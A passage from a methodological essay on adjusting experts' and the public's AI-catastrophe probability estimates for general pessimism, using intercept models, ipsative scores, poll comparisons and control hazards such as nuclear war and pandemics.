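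Adjustment can sometimes raise the mean. In a panel of two people who say 50% and 99%, removing the whole difference would raise the mean from 74.5% to 91%, because above 50% the lower answer moves by more percentage points than the higher one. Adjustment can also widen the spread if the people who give high figures for AI give low figures for everything else.

If everyone on Marta's panel, including Marta, had given odds 2.7 times higher on every question, her excesses and the correction would be the same, but her adjusted figure would be 22% instead of 9.4%. The model can't distinguish this shared pessimism from higher typical levels, because raising all the typical levels by one unit and lowering all the intercepts by one unit gives the same predicted answers. Setting the average intercept to zero is a convention that makes the model usable, and it doesn't show that the panel's average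 member is unbiased.

For the same reason, an adjusted figure depends on who else was on the panel. If Marta joined a panel whose typical answers on the controls were 3%, 1% and 0.01%, her intercept would be zero and her adjusted figure would stay at 20%. Changing the panel can move her figure more than any reasonable choice of weight. An analyst adjusting an AI researcher's figure has to decide whether to compare it with other researchers' figures or with everyone's.

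### Bias terms in other forecasting models

Researchers who combine experts' forecasts have used bias terms for years. They usually fix the level using questions whose answers are known, which the intercept model lacks.

Kahn starts with a decision maker who has a prior probability for an event and hears forecasts from several experts. For each expert, the model requires the average log-odds forecast for events that happened and the average for events that did not. The expert's bias, in log-odds, is the midpoint of those two averages minus the decision maker's prior. Suppose the prior is 50%, which is zero in log-odds, and an expert's forecasts average 2 for events that happened and 0 for events that did not. The bias is then +1. When this expert says 73%, which is about 1 in log-odds, the decision maker stays at 50%, because the expert says 73% when the evidence is evenly balanced.

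The model also corrects for overconfidence by pulling the remaining forecast towards the prior. If the same expert's forecasts have a variance of 2 around each average, they need no further correction, and a forecast of 95% becomes 87%. With a variance of 4, the forecasts are noisier than they should be for the information they contain, and 95% becomes 73%.

Kahn's method measures bias against the prior and the record of outcomes, so it could show that all ten experts on a panel are too gloomy. The intercept model can never show this about a whole panel. But Kahn's method needs events that happened as well as events that did not, and human extinction has never happened. When data are scarce, Kahn allows a decision maker to fill in missing quantities by judgement. For AI catastrophe, that would mean deciding in advance how gloomy the experts are, and the adjusted level would largely reflect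 that decision.

Another limitation is that Kahn tested the model on simulated experts and medical data rather than on human forecasters. The two medical data sets covered diabetes and liver disorders, and each measurement on a patient stood in for an expert. The model did well on simulated data built to match its assumptions, but it did not always beat simpler methods on the medical data.

*Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 2,300 people with at least a bachelor's degree. They forecast 166 political and economic events between 2011 and 2013, and rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. The forecasters had also taken personality tests, but the model grouped them only by self-rated expertise, with one bias term for each of the five groups.

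The bias term used by Satopää and colleagues multiplies the log-odds, whereas the intercept adds to them. A multiplier above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% and indicates overconfidence, while one below 1 pulls them towards 50% and indicates underconfidence. All five groups had multipliers below 1, though the groups that rated themselves more expert were generally less underconfident. They warn against applying this result to individuals, because the average forecast of a group of well-calibrated people can be too cautious.

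The difference between adding and multiplying matters because most answers about catastrophe are far below 50%, so a person who avoids extreme numbers will look gloomy. Suppose an invented forecaster agrees with Marta's panel about everything but shrinks every log-odds answer by a fifth. Their figures would be 8.7% for AI, 2.5% for nuclear war, 0.95% for a natural pandemic and 0.024% for an asteroid. All are higher than the panel's, and in log-odds the excess is largest for asteroids, the rarest hazard. The intercept model with loadings of 1 would subtract 1.04 units from the AI answer, giving 3.2%, which is below the panel's 5% even though the forecaster shares the panel's view of AI.

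Loadings that grow with the rarity of the hazard would prevent this mistake but would be wrong for someone like Marta, whose excesses are nearly the same on all three controls. A more flexible model could give each person both a shift and a stretch, but it would have to estimate twice as many numbers from the same few answers. A control question about a bad event that is likely to happen would help distinguish the two habits, because a gloomy person would give a higher figure than the panel and a person who avoids extremes would give a lower one.

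Satopää and colleagues faced the same kind of ambiguity about level, because doubling all their multipliers and halving the underlying log-odds would have predicted exactly the same forecasts. They first set the middle group's multiplier to 1, which let them estimate the other groups' multipliers relative to it from the forecasts alone. They then rescaled everything by the single number that gave the best scores on questions with known outcomes, which showed whether the groups were underconfident in absolute terms.

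Together, the bias terms and the rescaling improved accuracy modestly. On questions held back for testing, the best version of the model had an average Brier score of 0.096, against 0.100 for a version without either correction. The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. For these questions, the model also had more than a hundred resolved events to learn from.

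They decided against estimating a bias for each person because most people gave only one forecast per question and it was unclear how anyone could validate individual bias terms. An intercept that stays the same across questions eases the first problem, since every control question adds another observation, but it doesn't address the validation problem.

Researchers now also apply bias terms of this kind to AI forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained with different scoring rules and divides the improvement in each model's Brier score into lower bias, more information and less noise. Similar overall gains came from different combinations of the three. Measuring bias this way again requires known outcomes.

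### Can a model fix the level without outcomes?

Some models don't use questions with known answers, so they have to rely on an assumption instead. In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) built a hierarchical model for one-off events, such as whether a pump will fail during a flash flood. The model allows for correlation between the answers of experts who reason alike, so a large group of them does not count as many separate opinions. It also assumes that the experts' probabilities are centred on the true one. If they are all too high, the combined figure will be too high. Wilson and colleagues therefore interpret the result as describing the population of experts, and an adjusted AI average can describe no more than that.

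McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, make a similar point about models that estimate each respondent's calibration without knowing any answers. Such models identify a cluster of agreement and treat people as miscalibrated if their answers need systematic distortion to fit it. The intercept model treats Marta's estimates in much the same way. This is reasonable if the cluster is near the truth, but if most of the panel has missed something that Marta has not, the model will wrongly adjust her estimates toward the panel's.

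McCoy and Prelec's own approach is to ask people how they expect others to answer. If 60% of respondents choose an answer that 80% would have chosen had it been true, the shortfall is a sign that it is false. A well-informed minority can therefore outweigh the majority, so the method could in principle reveal an error shared by most of a panel. The 2022 tournament did ask participants to predict one another's forecasts. However, McCoy and Prelec tested the method on questions with checkable answers, including the prices of artworks and the diagnosis of skin lesions. The method also requires people to have some idea of how others would answer if the truth were different, and it is hard to see how forecasters would have learned this about human extinction.

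Control hazards with known frequencies would provide a more practical outside standard, since they could show whether a panel as a whole overestimates risk on at least some questions.

### What to do with answers of zero

An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so the model cannot use it unchanged. Zeros were uncommon in Karger and colleagues' tournament, but they came disproportionately from superforecasters. According to Grilo's table, superforecasters gave 6 of the 7 zeros for AI extinction, 8 of the 10 for nuclear extinction and 6 of the 9 for extinction from natural hazards. Grilo excludes the zeros, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, and supposes that these forecasters meant an astronomically low probability.

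Leaving out people who answered exactly zero raises the typical level that everyone else is compared with. It also treats people who gave nearly identical answers differently. In Grilo's data, 13 of the 161 answers on nuclear extinction were no higher than about 1 in 100 billion, and ten of those were exact zeros. The other three stay in the data and have enormous influence on the log-odds scale.

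The alternative is to replace each zero with a small number. Satopää and colleagues changed 0% to 1%. Kahn set a floor of 0.01% on individual probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's software package *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) includes a function for averaging odds that replaces zeros with a low percentile of the nonzero forecasts, by default the 5th. For natural hazards in the tournament, the 5th percentile is about 1 in 6.6 million by 2100.

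To see how much the choice matters, suppose Felix had said 0% instead of 0.001% for an asteroid catastrophe and given the same answers on everything else.

| Treatment of Felix's 0% for asteroids | His adjusted AI figure (originally 1%) |
|---|---|
| Replace with 1% | 0.5% |
| Replace with 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Leave out, using two controls | 2.4% |
| Replace with 1 in 6.6 million | 7.0% |
| Replace with 1 in a quadrillion | 89% |

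Replacing Felix's zero with 1%, as in the top row, makes an optimist look far more worried about asteroids than anyone else on the panel, whose typical answer is 0.003%. Even 0.01% is above the typical answer. Both conventions made sense for the data they came from, where events were much more common, and Satopää and colleagues found that the exact replacement made little difference to their results. But neither is suitable for very rare hazards.

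The bottom row is worse. Felix thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and an asteroid catastrophe even less likely, but the model's adjusted figure for him makes an AI catastrophe almost certain. This happens because one replacement value, which he never wrote, outweighs his other two answers. Using a percentile for each hazard is much safer, but it still moves Felix's figure from 2.4% to 7.0% because of a number taken from other people.

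It is better to record a zero as "below the smallest figure this person would write" and have the model allow for every value in that range. Felix's other answers suggest that he tends to answer one or two units below the panel, so the model would give little weight to values such as 1 in a quadrillion. The analyst has to choose a cut-off, but the result should depend on it much less than on a single replacement value. With few controls, a simpler option is to use the median excess instead of the average. Felix's zero then counts only as his lowest answer relative to the panel. His median excess is −1.62, and removing three quarters of it gives an AI figure of 3.3%.

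An answer of 0% for AI itself can't be adjusted this way. The log-odds of 0% are negative infinity, so any finite correction leaves the probability at 0%. Seven tournament participants gave that answer. An analyst can count them separately, or ask them for the largest probability they would call zero and adjust that.

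## What do ipsative scores keep, and what do they throw away?

An ipsative score expresses each of a person's answers relative to their other answers, so it doesn't require a panel, unlike the intercept method, which compares each person's answers with other people's. Ipsative scores keep the order of the answers, and sometimes the gaps between them, but lose their overall level. They can show which catastrophe a person considers most likely, but not how likely the person considers it.

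Ines and Paul, two more invented forecasters, both think AI is the most likely of three causes of catastrophe.

| Catastrophe by 2100 (invented figures) | Ines | Ines's score | Paul | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | +1.60 | 1% | +1.54 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | −0.80 | 0.1% | −0.77 |
| Pandemic | 1% | −0.80 | 0.1% | −0.77 |

Each score is the log-odds of an answer minus the average log-odds of that person's three answers, which is −3.80 for Ines and −6.14 for Paul. Ines thinks an AI catastrophe is ten times as likely as Paul does, but their AI scores are almost identical because the subtraction removes the difference between their averages. It does this whether Ines's higher average comes from her temperament or from good reasons to think all three hazards are more dangerous.

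### Three kinds of ipsative score

The psychologist Raymond Cattell coined the word "ipsative" in 1944 from the Latin for "self", as Abdi (2022) explains in *Ipsative Data*. Cattell contrasted ipsative units with raw units, such as marks on a test, and with normative units, which compare a person with other people. *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) defines scores mathematically as ipsative if they add up to the same total for everyone. Abdi writes that analysts can also treat ordinary ratings as ipsative when raters seem to agree on the order but use the scale differently. For example, one teacher might give the best essay 10 out of 50 and another might give it full marks.

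Subtracting a person's average, as in the table, keeps the gaps between their answers. An analyst can also divide by the standard deviation of the person's answers, which removes differences in how widely people spread them. The invented forecaster who shrank all the panel's log-odds by a fifth would then get exactly the panel's scores, instead of looking gloomy. But the scores would no longer show how much more likely a person thinks one hazard is than another. Ines and Paul both get 1.41 for AI after the division, and so would someone who said 1.1% for AI and 1% for each of the others.

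Ranking keeps only the order, so an answer of 0% doesn't need to be replaced. Ranks also stay the same whether people answer in percentages or odds, provided the format doesn't change which hazards they consider more likely. In a forced-choice question, people rank the hazards or pick the most likely one directly, without stating probabilities.

### How the scores relate to the intercept

Subtracting the average is the intercept method with no shrinkage, equal loadings for every hazard and the AI answer included in the average. With k answers, one of them about AI,

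*AI score = (k − 1)/k × (AI log-odds − average log-odds of the controls)*

Ines's AI answer is 2.40 units above her average control answer, and two thirds of that is 1.60. The fraction is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so including the AI answer shrinks the scores without changing their order.

To turn a score back into a probability, the analyst needs a level from another source, such as a panel. If the panel's typical answer is 0.3% for both nuclear war and pandemics, removing each person's full excess on those two hazards gives AI figures of 3.2% for Ines and 2.9% for Paul. If the typical answer is 1%, the figures are 10% and 9.3%. Shrinkage would preserve more of their disagreement. With a weight of two thirds and a typical answer of 0.3%, the figures would be 4.7% and 2.1%.

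An analyst also needs a panel to interpret a score. Clemans warns that scores are meaningless unless the analyst puts the measures on a common scale before subtracting anyone's average. For catastrophe figures, this means at least subtracting the panel's typical log-odds for each hazard.

### What the subtraction does to correlations

A person's scores add up to zero, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. If Ines reads about a new virus and raises her pandemic figure from 1% to 10%, her AI score falls from 1.60 to 0.80, although she still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%.

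The same constraint creates negative correlations across a panel. Call the scores on k hazards d₁ to dₖ. Their sum is zero for every person, so the covariance of d₁ with the sum is zero too:

*Var(d₁) + Cov(d₁, d₂) + … + Cov(d₁, dₖ) = 0*

The covariances between d₁ and the other scores must therefore add up to minus the variance of d₁. If all the scores have the same variance, dividing by it turns the covariances into correlations that add up to −1. With k hazards there are k − 1 of these correlations, so their average is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three hazards, −0.33 for four and −0.125 for nine.

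This happens even if the original answers were strongly and positively related. Suppose the answers on three hazards have equal variances and every pair correlates at 0.9. After the subtraction, every pair correlates at exactly −0.5, just as it would if the original answers had been unrelated. Nobody could have discovered from ipsative scores that estimates in the 2022 tournament were correlated across topics.

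Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among many answers, would normally be a good way to look for a general factor of doom. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, explain that the maximum-likelihood version doesn't work on fully ipsative scores, because each person's last score can be calculated from the others. Principal components analysis, a related technique, does work but tends to produce artificial opposites. An analyst might conclude that forecasters divide into AI worriers and nuclear worriers when most people who worry about one also worry about the other.

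Abdi shows how much the choice of method can matter, using an example in which six raters score five items. The normative analysis mainly contrasts the rater who gave the highest marks with the rater who gave the lowest. The ipsative analysis puts those two on the same side and mainly contrasts raters who prefer different items. With catastrophe figures, a normative analysis would mostly separate people who give high figures from people who give low ones, while an ipsative analysis would separate people by which hazards they put first.

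Ipsative scores also distort relationships with outside measures, because their covariances with any outside variable must sum to zero. Suppose a researcher gave forecasters a personality questionnaire, as ramekin proposed, and neuroticism raised their figures for every hazard. If it raised them all equally, it would be unrelated to every ipsative score. If the increase were largest for AI, neurotic people would seem *less* worried than others about at least one other hazard.

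### Comparing one person with another

Clemans uses invented scores for ten graduate students to show how comparisons between people go wrong. One student scored 600 on a qualifying examination and another scored 500, but the second had the higher ipsative score for the examination because the first had done even better on two other measures. All ten students also had the same score for stage of education, but after the subtraction, stage of education became the most variable of the four measures because it now reflected only how high or low each student's other scores were.

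Something similar would happen if forecasters all copied one published figure for asteroids. Suppose Ines and Paul both add an answer of 0.01% for an asteroid catastrophe. Paul's asteroid score is then −2.3 and Ines's is −4.1, so he looks far more worried about asteroids than she does. Their AI scores, which had been almost equal, are now 2.3 and 3.0.

Psychologists have made this criticism of ipsative personality tests for decades. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recount Hicks's 1970 example of a group of scientists whose average score for aesthetic interests may be low simply because their score for theoretical interests is so high. They may still care about beauty as much as anyone else. Similarly, AI researchers who rank nuclear war low may fear it more than the public does.

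Ipsative scores cause little distortion when a test measures many fairly independent traits, because few people are high or low on most of them. In carefully designed questionnaires with 30 or more traits, ipsative scores put people in largely the same order as ordinary scores do. But catastrophe surveys cover far fewer hazards, and the same people tend to give high figures for all of them.

### Can forced choices recover the level?

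Forced-choice questions remove the overall level but can improve the information that remains. When managers rate employees, a single impression often raises or lowers all of an employee's ratings, much as disposition might raise or lower a forecaster's figures. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite research in which making managers choose between descriptions, instead of rating each one, increased correlations with related personal attributes by as much as 50%.

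Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the problems of ipsative data on the scoring, not the questions. Traditional scoring gives points for each rank as if the ranks were absolute ratings. Their alternative builds on Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment, which assumes that each statement has some value for a person and that the person chooses the one with the higher value. A ranking of four statements is equivalent to six choices between pairs. In the model, a statement's value depends on its general appeal, on how strongly the person has the trait it describes, and on something specific to that statement. With enough choices, the model can estimate how strongly a person has each trait compared with other people, as well as compared with the person's other traits.

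The illustrative questionnaire has 128 statements in 32 blocks of four and measures 16 traits. A single ranking of five hazards contains far less information. More choices wouldn't necessarily help, because in this model a choice between AI and nuclear war depends only on the difference between their values. If disposition adds the same amount to both, it cancels out. If it adds more to AI, gloomy people will choose AI more often, but so will people with specific reasons to fear AI.

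Comparing a hazard with an event of known probability would recover the level. A researcher could ask Ines whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100, then change the number of balls until she judges the two equally likely. This would recover her 10% and Paul's 1%, but also whatever disposition had contributed to those figures.

### Polls that ask people to choose

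Some polls about human extinction are ipsative in effect because they make people choose between causes. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the single most likely cause. It estimated that 4% of the population would choose AI and 42% nuclear war. The same month, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about nine causes separately, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, while 70% said this of nuclear weapons. AI ranked below nuclear war in both polls, but its share was 11 times larger in YouGov's.

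The difference also appears within a single sample. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 22% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but most of them must have picked something else as the most likely cause.

Separate ratings can also show whether people worry about everything or nothing. In YouGov's poll, 10% were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes and 17% about none. If concern about each cause were unrelated to concern about the others, the shares would have been about 0.07% and 0.3%. Some of the excess arises because nuclear weapons and world war overlap, and inattentive people may give the same answer to every item. But the excess still suggests that people have a strong general tendency to worry more or less about all the causes, which could come from beliefs as well as disposition. A poll asking for the top three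 causes would not show this, because someone who worries about everything and someone who worries about nothing could give the same three.

YouGov's results also help show which differences between groups are specific to AI. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). By age, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. This age gap was about as large for extinction in general (62% and 29%) and for several other causes, though not for nuclear weapons or world war. Much of the age difference may therefore have little to do with AI.

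Limiting the number of choices can create misleading differences between groups. In *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), 1,452 British adults each listed three likely causes of extinction without seeing any options. An estimated 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9% AI. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI more often than other voters did. Elsey and Moss suggest that this may be only because they were less likely to use one of their three answers on climate change.

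American polls fit this explanation. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats would pick AI as the most likely cause. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which allowed up to three choices, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change. The gap on AI is small enough to be sampling error. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers polls that asked about concern over AI directly. Liberals and conservatives differed little in 2023 (42% and 45%), but by September 2026 liberals were more worried (61% and 44%).

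Questions that allow "up to" three answers are only partly ipsative, because people can leave choices unused. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons who chose nuclear war in a YouGov poll rose from 43% to 61%, while the shares for other causes barely changed, so many people must have had an unused choice before. In the 2025 US poll, respondents made only about 2.1 choices on average.

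The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of these risks, has asked Americans four times to rank the three most likely causes of extinction. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The last figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the public fears extinction from AI, because even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion can name three causes. As one commenter on the results objected, people with wildly different estimates of the risk could list the same three.

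The organisation uses the question to measure awareness, and for that purpose the question has an advantage over asking for probabilities. When the organisation asked for probabilities, many people who saw no existential risk from AI still gave a figure for it, sometimes a high one. Trends were usually similar with both methods.

Recent polls show the same gap between rating a risk and ranking it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The ranking measures importance rather than probability, and voters may prefer to focus on problems they expect politicians to solve. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in September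 about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That figure doesn't depend on how people rank AI against other issues, but without answers on other hazards, we can't tell how many of them would give the same answer about any hazard.

### When the level matters

Ipsative scores suit decisions about priorities. If Ines and Paul divided a fixed budget between preventing AI catastrophes, nuclear war and pandemics, and considered only how likely each was, they would divide it in almost the same way. But they would disagree about how large the budget should be. If the three hazards are independent, Ines's figures imply a 12% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2100, and Paul's imply 1.2%.

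The scores do not show how likely an AI catastrophe is. A government deciding whether to delay a powerful AI system would want to know whether the chance was closer to 10% or 1%, and it could not learn that from Ines's and Paul's scores, which are nearly the same.

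## Which hazards can serve as control questions?

The best available control is probably a mixture of questions about supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and nuclear war, along with a few questions whose answers are already known, because no single hazard makes a good control question. The choice of control can matter more than the statistics. In the 2022 tournament's data, one plausible control would leave the AI experts' median for extinction at 3%, while another would cut it to 0.03%.

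### Negative controls

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not. Older people who get a flu vaccine are much less likely to die over the winter than those who don't, but they may have already been healthier. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), Lisa Jackson and colleagues looked at deaths before the flu season, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent. Vaccinated people's risk of death was 61% lower than unvaccinated people's. During the flu season it was only 44% lower, so a difference in health could account for all of the apparent benefit.

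Deaths before the flu season are a negative control outcome, which means that the treatment, here the flu vaccine, cannot affect them but hidden differences between people can. *Negative Controls* (2010), by Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen, sets out the general method. For a forecaster's AI catastrophe figure, the arguments about AI correspond to the vaccine, disposition corresponds to underlying health, and the same forecaster's estimate of asteroid risk is the negative control.

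Finding a bias this way is easier than removing it, because the bias may affect the control and AI answers by different amounts. Tchetgen Tchetgen proposed a correction in *The Control Outcome Calibration Approach for Causal Inference With Unobserved Confounding* (2014). An analyst tries possible values for the treatment's effect and subtracts each from the treated people's outcomes. The right value is the one at which treatment no longer helps predict the control outcome among people whose remaining outcomes are equal.

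An analyst could treat AI experts as the treated group and superforecasters as the untreated one. This approach allows disposition to shift the two answers by different amounts, which plain subtraction does not. But it assumes that the AI answer, with the effect of expertise removed, captures everything else that makes the two groups' control answers differ. Personal views about AI also affect that answer, making it a less precise measure of disposition. If those views vary as much as disposition does, and disposition shifts both answers equally, the method subtracts twice as much as it should.

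Every version of the method depends on why the AI and control answers vary together. Let A be a person's log-odds answer on AI, C their answer on the control, and D their disposition. The λs are the two answers' loadings, and R is everything else in each answer. If R is unrelated to disposition, then

*Cov(A, C) = λ_A λ_C Var(D) + Cov(R_A, R_C)*

A good control has a high loading, so that disposition affects the answer, and makes the last term zero, so that nothing else affects both answers. If disposition contributes 3 to the covariance and everything else contributes 1, a quarter of any correction based on that control will remove something other than disposition. General beliefs about the world belong to R for every hazard, so no hazard makes the last term exactly zero.

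These two requirements conflict because disposition probably has the most influence on questions about new, frightening and poorly understood dangers, and those dangers are also the most likely to share causes with AI catastrophe.

### The candidates

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by the American policy research organisation RAND, covers AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Apart from AI, these are the obvious candidates for control questions, though natural and engineered pandemics need separate questions.

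Asteroids are the hazard most clearly separate from AI, but a well-read forecaster can answer a question about them without making any judgement. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million over a century, and someone who copies that figure reveals nothing about their own disposition. Suppose Marta, the invented forecaster who said 20% for AI, had copied her panel's asteroid figure instead of giving her own. Looking up that one figure would lower her average excess on the three controls from 1.18 to 0.78 log-odds units and raise her adjusted AI figure from 9.4% to 12%.

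Estimating the risk from supervolcanoes takes more judgement. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the largest eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, with a range from 5,200 to 48,000. Earlier estimates were between 45,000 and 714,000 years. The central figure implies a chance of about 0.5% by 2100, but a forecaster still has to estimate how many people would starve in the cold years after an eruption. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from all natural hazards except disease at 0.05%. If they accepted the newer eruption rate, they must have thought that at most one such eruption in nine would kill more than a tenth of humanity.

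Both natural hazards are also imperfect controls for disposition. A forecaster can look up how often the event happens, and the rest of the answer depends on how well they think people would cope, which partly reflects a considered belief about how fragile civilisation is. Disposition can still influence the answer when a forecaster is unsure about either part, as most people are about volcanoes.

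Natural pandemics also have a historical record, but forecasters adjust it. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that teams most often put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several noted that this would imply a chance of about 20–24% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 3.63%, and the median expert on biological risk gave 8.14%. Both groups had adjusted the historical rate far downwards, mainly because of modern medicine. How much to trust modern medicine is a matter of judgement, so disposition can affect the answer. Natural pandemics are also fairly separate from AI, although someone who expects AI to speed up vaccine development has reason to give a lower figure.

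Nuclear war is better still in this respect, because forecasters disagree about what the historical record is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that forecasters most often gave nuclear catastrophe a base rate of zero, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humans. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Some tried to count near misses and guess how likely each had been to end in war. One team noted that these choices could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

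Nuclear war is an imperfect control because people also disagree about it for technical reasons. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Others doubted that a global war would cause one. The experts expected more use of nuclear weapons than the superforecasters did, but fewer warheads and fewer nuclear-armed countries, so they were not more pessimistic about every nuclear question. AI could also affect the risk of nuclear war, so nuclear war is less separate from AI than volcanoes are.

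Engineered pandemics make a poor control question because AI could help people build pathogens. Subtracting a person's pandemic estimate from their AI estimate would therefore remove some of the risk they attribute to AI. This is a problem even though engineered pandemics are probably the hazard that feels most like AI to a forecaster. They would come from a new technology, they are frightening, and they have no catastrophic precedent.

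Climate change is the weakest candidate. Political identity strongly influences the answers, as the gap between Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's polling shows, and by September 2026 liberals and conservatives differed on AI too. An adjustment based on climate change could therefore end up correcting for politics rather than disposition. Climate change also harms people gradually, so a person's estimate for it reveals little about how they judge a sudden catastrophe, such as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. Climate questions may still be useful for studying how the public ranks its worries.

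### Matching severity, date and format

A control question should be about the same kind of outcome as the AI question. In the tournament, the gap between nuclear experts' and superforecasters' estimates grew quickly with the severity of the outcome.

| Nuclear outcome by 2030 | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use of a weapon kills over 1,000 people | 4.5% | 4% | 0.12 |
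| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 1% | 0.5% | 0.70 |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | 0.02% | 0.001% | 3.00 |

Only four nuclear experts answered the question in the top row, so that gap is uncertain, but the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about how bad a nuclear winter would be than about whether a war would happen. Some of the widening may also come from how people handle tiny probabilities. In either case, a question about a single nuclear explosion would be a poor control for AI extinction.

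Dates matter as well, because the gaps for AI and nuclear war change at different rates.

| Gap in log-odds for extinction | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts minus superforecasters, on AI | 5.30 | 3.61 | 2.09 |
| Nuclear experts minus superforecasters, on nuclear war | 3.00 | 2.49 | 2.01 |

Subtracting the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on nuclear catastrophe would remove 57% of their gap on AI catastrophe for 2030 and 96% of it for 2100. Using nuclear answers for 2030 to adjust AI answers for 2100 would remove more than the entire gap, so the AI experts would appear less worried about AI than the superforecasters.

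The strongest evidence that question format matters comes from the public survey that ran alongside the tournament, where median estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the format changed. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

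The follow-up changed two things, so either the odds format or the examples could have caused the drop. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed testing them separately, for instance by giving people rare examples in percentages and common examples in odds.

On the log-odds scale, the median for all extinction fell by 13.6 units and the median for AI extinction by 13.3. The new format therefore had almost the same effect as a single, very large shift in everyone's disposition. This effect would not cancel out completely in comparisons between people, because some are probably more used to small probabilities and would change their answers less.

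A person who answers 1 in 1,000 for AI extinction in either format would look like an optimist in the percentage format, 3.0 units below the public's median of 2%. In the odds format, where the median is 1 in 30 million, the same answer would be 10.3 units above it. If the AI question used percentages and the controls used odds, the adjustment would treat familiarity with small numbers as disposition.

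Other details of the procedure should also match between the control and AI questions. The tournament's organisers worried that discussing how pathogens could kill everyone might give people dangerous ideas, so they asked about biological catastrophe and extinction only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. The AI forecasts went through months of debate. Williams reports that between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude, while the experts' rose slightly. A control answer given quickly may therefore differ from the one the same person would have given after more thought.

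### The expert–superforecaster gap

The tournament's medians show how much the choice of control can matter. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, a gap of 2.09 log-odds units. Suppose we treat the gap between the two groups on another hazard as a difference in disposition and, for simplicity, subtract all of it from the experts' AI figure, with loadings of 1 and no shrinkage.

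| Control (extinction by 2100) | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap | AI experts' 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards except disease | about 0.004% | 0.0043% | about 0 | about 3% |
| Nuclear war, experts from other fields | 0.19% | 0.074% | 0.94 | 1.2% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1.71 | 0.55% |
| Nuclear war, nuclear experts | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2.01 | 0.41% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 4.62 | 0.03% |

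Using the nuclear experts' answers as the control removes almost all of the disagreement about AI, because it brings the AI experts' figure to 0.41%, very close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Using natural hazards removes none of the disagreement. Using engineered pathogens would reverse it, putting the AI experts' figure at less than a tenth of the superforecasters'.

The results for catastrophe are less extreme but still vary widely. The AI experts gave 12% and the superforecasters 2.13%, a gap of 1.84 units.

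| Control (catastrophe by 2100) | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap | AI experts' 12% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | −0.16 | 14% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.74 | 6.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1.34 | 3.4% |

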